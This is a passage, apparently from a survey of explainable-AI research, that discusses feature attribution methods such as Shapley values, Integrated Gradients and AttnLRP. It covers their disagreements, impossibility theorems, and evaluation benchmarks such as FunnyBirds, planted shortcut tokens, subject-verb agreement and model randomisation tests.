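|---|---|---|
| Nothing (x = 0, y = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A reference review that contains only "bad" (x = 0, y = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| The average over a collection where 50% of reviews contain "not" and 90% contain "bad" | 0.475 | 0.075 |

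For the last row, assume that the two words occur independently. The expected output is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 when neither word is known, 0.9 when only "not" is known, and 0.5 when only "bad" is known. The scores are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\tfrac12(0.9-0.45)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.475,\qquad \phi_{\text{bad}}=\tfrac12(0.5-0.45)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.075$$

"Bad" gets little credit here because most reviews contain it. Each row is an answer to a sensible question. For example, the second row explains why this review is positive when a review with "bad" alone would not be.

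Sarpong and Commey describe a further choice that averaging over a collection requires. The method can fill in missing words from any review, or only from reviews that match the words still visible. Suppose a classifier's output depends only on whether "superb" appears, and half of the reviews contain both "superb" and "acting" while the other half contain neither. Filling in from any review gives "superb" a score of 0.5 and "acting" a score of 0. Filling in from matching reviews gives each word 0.25, because every review that contains "acting" also contains "superb". The second version gives credit to a word that doesn't affect the classifier's output, but it never runs the classifier on a combination of words that doesn't occur in the data.

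A network can also use an input that, on its own, carries no information about the label. Suppose one input measures an object's brightness plus the room's lighting, and a second measures only the lighting. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the object's brightness. The second input affects the output, so a removal test would mark it as important, but a definition that requires important features to be statistically associated with the label would not.

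Integrated Gradients introduces one more dependence because it uses the function's values between the baseline and the input. The products x·y and x²·y both match x AND y whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each word 1/2 for x·y. For x²·y, it gives

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac23\ \text{ to "not"},\qquad \int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13\ \text{ to "bad"}$$

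The two functions give the same output for every possible review, since no review contains half a word, but their explanations differ. For photographs, there is also the question of whether a map should cover the whole object or only the pixels that decide the prediction, which Chefer and colleagues left open.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers. That holds for the disagreements above, but others come from errors in calculation. For example, a program that estimates Shapley values from ten masked copies of a photograph produces numbers that do not match the definition of Shapley values.

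### Three assumptions behind faithfulness tests

Contribution has no agreed definition, and Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of faithfulness in the literature either. However, they traced the existing tests of faithfulness back to three assumptions.

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied on this when they trained models to predict alike but attend differently.
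- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Stability tests such as max-sensitivity depend on this.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another. Heat maps and removal tests need this one.

The "not bad" classifier violates the linearity assumption, because "not" contributes everything when "bad" is present and nothing when it is absent. The model assumption is doubtful too. Under it, Integrated Gradients is unfaithful because it explains x·y and x²·y differently. But one could argue that the two functions compute their answers in different ways and that a faithful explanation should show this. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions without endorsing them, and note that critics have had good reason to question the linearity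 assumption.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Every explanation leaves out information, so researchers can always find an input where it departs from the model's reasoning, and many papers have done so. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. A method might be good enough for film reviews even if it fails on question answering. This standard is more useful in practice, but it requires a way to measure degrees of faithfulness, which they leave as an open problem.

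### How much do methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

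The researchers turned these concerns into metrics. Suppose one method ranks "superb", "acting" and "drags" highest in a review, in that order, while another ranks "superb", "drags" and "plot" highest. Feature agreement is the share of top features that both methods select, here 2/3. Rank agreement also requires the same position, which only "superb" satisfies, so it is 1/3. Sign agreement requires both methods to select a feature and give it the same sign. If they agree on the sign of "superb", but the first scores "drags" as evidence for the label and the second scores it as evidence against, sign agreement is also 1/3.

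Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. On an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs classified by ResNet-18, agreement depended on whether the methods scored larger regions of the image or individual pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels. The study included no transformers, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

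Some of this disagreement arises because the methods are defined to measure different things. On a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the model's output is to each feature, while the other two methods estimate how much each feature contributes to the output, so all four could be working properly.

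Users have little to guide them when explanations conflict. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. According to the researchers, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or showed no idea how to decide. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. They had no way to check which explanation was accurate, so this preference reflects Kernel SHAP's reputation at least as much as its accuracy.

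*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the network so that attribution methods agree about it more, and lets the user set how much agreement to aim for. This may be convenient for someone building a new model, but it changes the model being explained and doesn't help to choose a method for an existing one. Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness, because two methods can make the same mistake.

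### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that some popular methods can fail to help users predict a model's behavior, even though this goal doesn't require finding one true explanation. The theorem covers complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. It is linear if, roughly, its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function.

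Suppose the user wants to know whether slightly increasing an input would raise the output. With a single input, completeness alone determines the score. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 2, and consider two models:

| Input | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 (real input) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The score is 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. But increasing the input from 2 raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B, so the user cannot tell from the score whether the output will rise or fall.

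The theorem extends this to many inputs. Let sensitivity be the chance that the user says "yes" when the answer is yes, and specificity the chance that the user says "no" when the answer is no. Someone who ignores the model and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any such guesser's two numbers add up to 1. For a user who relies only on the scores of a complete and linear method, the theorem shows that in the worst case

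$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

so the scores may be no better than guessing.

This result requires that the method be complete and linear, and that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, so that its behaviour near the input is of little use for predicting its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. Linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere, so the scores remain informative for them.

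The theorem also leaves other ways to answer the user's question. The gradient is enough for tiny changes to an input, and for larger changes the user can run the model on many altered inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends stating the task first and finds that such repeated runs can outperform more complex attribution methods. In the table, a single run at an input of 3 tells the models apart.

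The theorem limits what a user can safely conclude from certain scores about the model's behaviour. This is a narrower claim than the one Sarpong and Commey attribute to it, that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The theorem doesn't show that these scores are uninformative for the networks people actually train, because the worst case may be rare. Rollout and Transformer Attribution fall outside its scope because their scores do not add up to the change in output, but this doesn't make them more informative.

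*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which concerns retraining. Suppose "superb" and "brilliant" almost always appear together in the training reviews. One training run may produce a model that relies on "superb", while another produces an equally accurate model that relies on "brilliant". A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it is not stable. Ranking the two words as tied would avoid this, but the ranking would then be incomplete. The proof is short and was checked with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. The limit matters most to someone who wants to learn about the data or about models in general. Someone who wants a heat map for one trained model can accept that the map would change after retraining.

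### Synthetic images with known parts

Some researchers construct the data themselves so they know which evidence a successful model needs. Arras, Osman and Samek did this in CLEVR-XAI (2022), which uses questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. For a question such as "What colour is the small cube?", the correct region is the cube. One measure they introduced is the share of positive relevance that falls on the correct region, which is close to the energy-based pointing game.

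The scenes in CLEVR-XAI make the correct region much less ambiguous than a hand-drawn outline in a photograph does. But a network may need to use other objects to identify the right one. For example, it has to rule out a large cube to identify the small cube next to it, so a heat map that marks both could be faithful. According to Nishankar and colleagues' overview of earlier benchmarks, CLEVR-XAI tested gradient methods and relatives of Grad-CAM only on convolutional networks, so its ranking can't show which method works best on a transformer.

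Hesse and colleagues did include an ordinary vision transformer in their tests on FunnyBirds, the dataset they built. It contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images, all computer-generated, of 50 invented bird species. Each species is a unique combination of parts, drawn at random from the 2,592 combinations possible with 4 beaks, 3 sets of eyes, 4 of feet, 6 of wings and 9 tails. The images have random background objects and vary in lighting and viewpoint.

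The main advantage is that the tester can remove a beak and render the bird again without leaving a grey square. The classifier is also trained on incomplete birds. If a bird without a beak could belong to three species, the training label gives each of them equal probability. Removing a part therefore doesn't produce an image unfamiliar to the classifier, which avoids a major weakness of patch removal.

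Hesse and colleagues add up the heat map's scores within each part and compare each total with the change in output when that part is removed. They call these changes "ground-truth" importances, and use the quotation marks because the comparison assumes that a simplified version of the model handles each part separately. A species might be the only one with its combination of beak and tail, and also the only one with its combination of wings and feet. Removing any one of these four parts leaves one of the pairs intact, which is enough to identify the bird. Each part therefore has an importance of zero when removed alone, even though the classifier needs some of them.

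Another measure in FunnyBirds addresses this by listing every set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species. It finds the sufficient set that overlaps most with the parts the heat map marks as important, then calculates the share of this set that the map found:

$$\text{score}=\max_i\frac{|\text{marked parts}\cap\text{sufficient set}_i|}{|\text{sufficient set}_i|}$$

In the example, a map that marks the beak and tail scores 1, and so does a map that marks the wings and feet. A map that marks all five parts also scores 1, so a separate measure penalises irrelevant parts. The maximum makes the test fair to every sufficient explanation, but it also prevents the test from determining which set the classifier used. If the classifier relied on the wings and feet, a map of the beak and tail would be wrong but still score 1.

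Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. They had to choose how to turn each kind of explanation into scores for the five parts, and they warn that comparisons between different kinds of explanation are not completely fair.

There is some reason to expect the results to hold for more realistic images. FunnyBirds also tested real backgrounds and textured parts, and the analysis hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions. But the backgrounds in FunnyBirds are random, so they carry no information about the species. In natural photographs, boats usually appear with water, and a classifier may well learn to use the water to recognize them. Good results on FunnyBirds don't show that a method can reveal this kind of reliance. The same test would also be less reliable on ImageNet classifiers, which were not trained on images with parts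 cleanly removed.

### Shortcut words planted in sentiment data

For text, researchers can plant the evidence in real reviews. In 2022, Bastings and colleagues inserted special tokens into some of the training texts for BERT and LSTM classifiers and made these tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token means positive and another means negative. In harder versions, the label depends on a combination of tokens or on their order. If the trained classifier labels new texts according to the planted tokens, the tester knows it learned the shortcut, and a good attribution method should rank these tokens at the top.

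Testing with planted words comes closer to a known answer than human rationales do, because the tester can confirm that the classifier uses those words. The task is also realistic, since finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to use heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse classifier, for example, similarly relied on a copyright tag.

Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular configurations performed poorly even on the simplest shortcuts. They advised repeating the test for each new combination of task and model and using whichever method does best there.

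However, a method that passes this test may not work as well on ordinary sentiment. A planted token decides the label by itself, while the evidence in a real review is spread over many words that differ in strength and sometimes contradict each other. A method could reliably rank the planted token first and still rank the remaining words badly. The combined shortcuts also have the same problem as "not bad". If two tokens determine the label only together, it is reasonable to require both to rank near the top, but the test provides no correct way to divide the credit between them.

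### Subject-verb agreement and ALTI-Logit

The subject-verb agreement test that Arras and colleagues used needs no planted words. Their dataset has about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb. In "The reviews of the film were", for example, the misleading noun is "film". The subject counts as the correct evidence, and an automatic parser identified it.

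They compared AttnLRP with Ali and colleagues' relevance rules and with ALTI-Logit, a method by Ferrando and colleagues that also divides the output score among parts of the model. ALTI-Logit starts from the final token's vector, which is the sum of what every attention block and feed-forward network added along the residual connections. It calculates how much each addition raised the score, then splits each attention block's share among the tokens the block attended to. Like Ali and colleagues' rules, it treats attention weights and the denominator in layer normalisation as constants. It traces these tokens back to the input by multiplying mixing tables across layers, much as rollout does.

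ALTI-Logit does not trace the feed-forward networks' shares any further back. If a feed-forward network at the final token turns information about "reviews" into a preference for "were", ALTI-Logit leaves the credit with that network, while the relevance rules pass it back to "reviews".

The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. LRP stands for Ali and colleagues' rules.

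| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient×Input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
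| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

(The researchers did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, which normalises at a different point in each layer.)

ALTI-Logit performs best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama 3, but on BERT-base AttnLRP only ties with the plain gradient. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between such similar models. The ranking also depends on the measure. When they measured the share of positive relevance on the subject, Ali and colleagues' rules narrowly beat ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models (0.367 against 0.342 on the smaller one).

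Even with a rule of grammar, establishing the correct answer took some work. Ferrando and colleagues had used a similar test, but they marked the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. They measured the average of one divided by the subject's rank, where 1 is perfect, and reported about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. Arras and colleagues obtained 0.81 with the correct subjects, so the labeling error had made the method look much worse than it was.

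A further measure counted a token as correct if its score was positive inside the subject, or zero or negative outside it. All three decomposition methods scored between 0.23 and 0.45 on this measure, below the 0.50 for random scores. Arras and colleagues concluded that the measure wrongly treated positive scores outside the subject as incorrect. This is reasonable, since in "These reviews of the film were", the word "these" also marks the plural. But it means they partly judged the test by how established methods scored on it, which they could not have done if the correct explanation were known independently.

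The models also received different parts of the sentence. GPT-2 and Llama received only the words before the verb, while BERT also received the words after it. If the sentence continues with a word such as "themselves", BERT can use that word to identify the plural. A map that highlights "themselves" would then be faithful but would count as a failure.

The grammar test involves one clear rule and usually one decisive word, so its results are a poor guide to how well a method ranks the many weaker pieces of evidence in a film review.

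### Randomising the model

Another approach needs no correct explanation and instead checks whether the heat map depends on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the heat map at each step. The random network no longer recognises anything, so a map that explained the trained network should change considerably.

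Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method for convolutional networks that discards negative signals during the backward pass. Its maps hardly changed and still showed clear outlines of the object, because the method largely works like an edge detector. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Atanasova and colleagues' comparison with untrained networks applies the same logic to text.

A clear failure is strong evidence against a method, but passing proves little. A program that ignores the photograph and generates random noise from the network's weights would explain nothing, but it would pass because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed.

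Later researchers have questioned whether even a failure is always conclusive. Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that randomising the later layers leaves much of the network's activity intact. Strong features can remain strong, so even a sound method may return a similar map. They also found that the usual measures of similarity favour noisy methods, because two noisy maps differ whatever the cause. Yona and Greenfeld had argued in 2021 that the outcome also depends on the task. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a map for almost any network, even one with random weights, will highlight it.

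Transformers make the results harder to interpret. Residual connections carry each patch's content past a randomised block, so the map can legitimately keep some resemblance to the photograph. Rollout and raw attention are class-agnostic and do not use the final classifier, so randomising only that layer leaves their maps unchanged even though the model's answers become meaningless. Those maps may still accurately show where the [CLS] token collected its information, because randomising the classifier does not affect that process.
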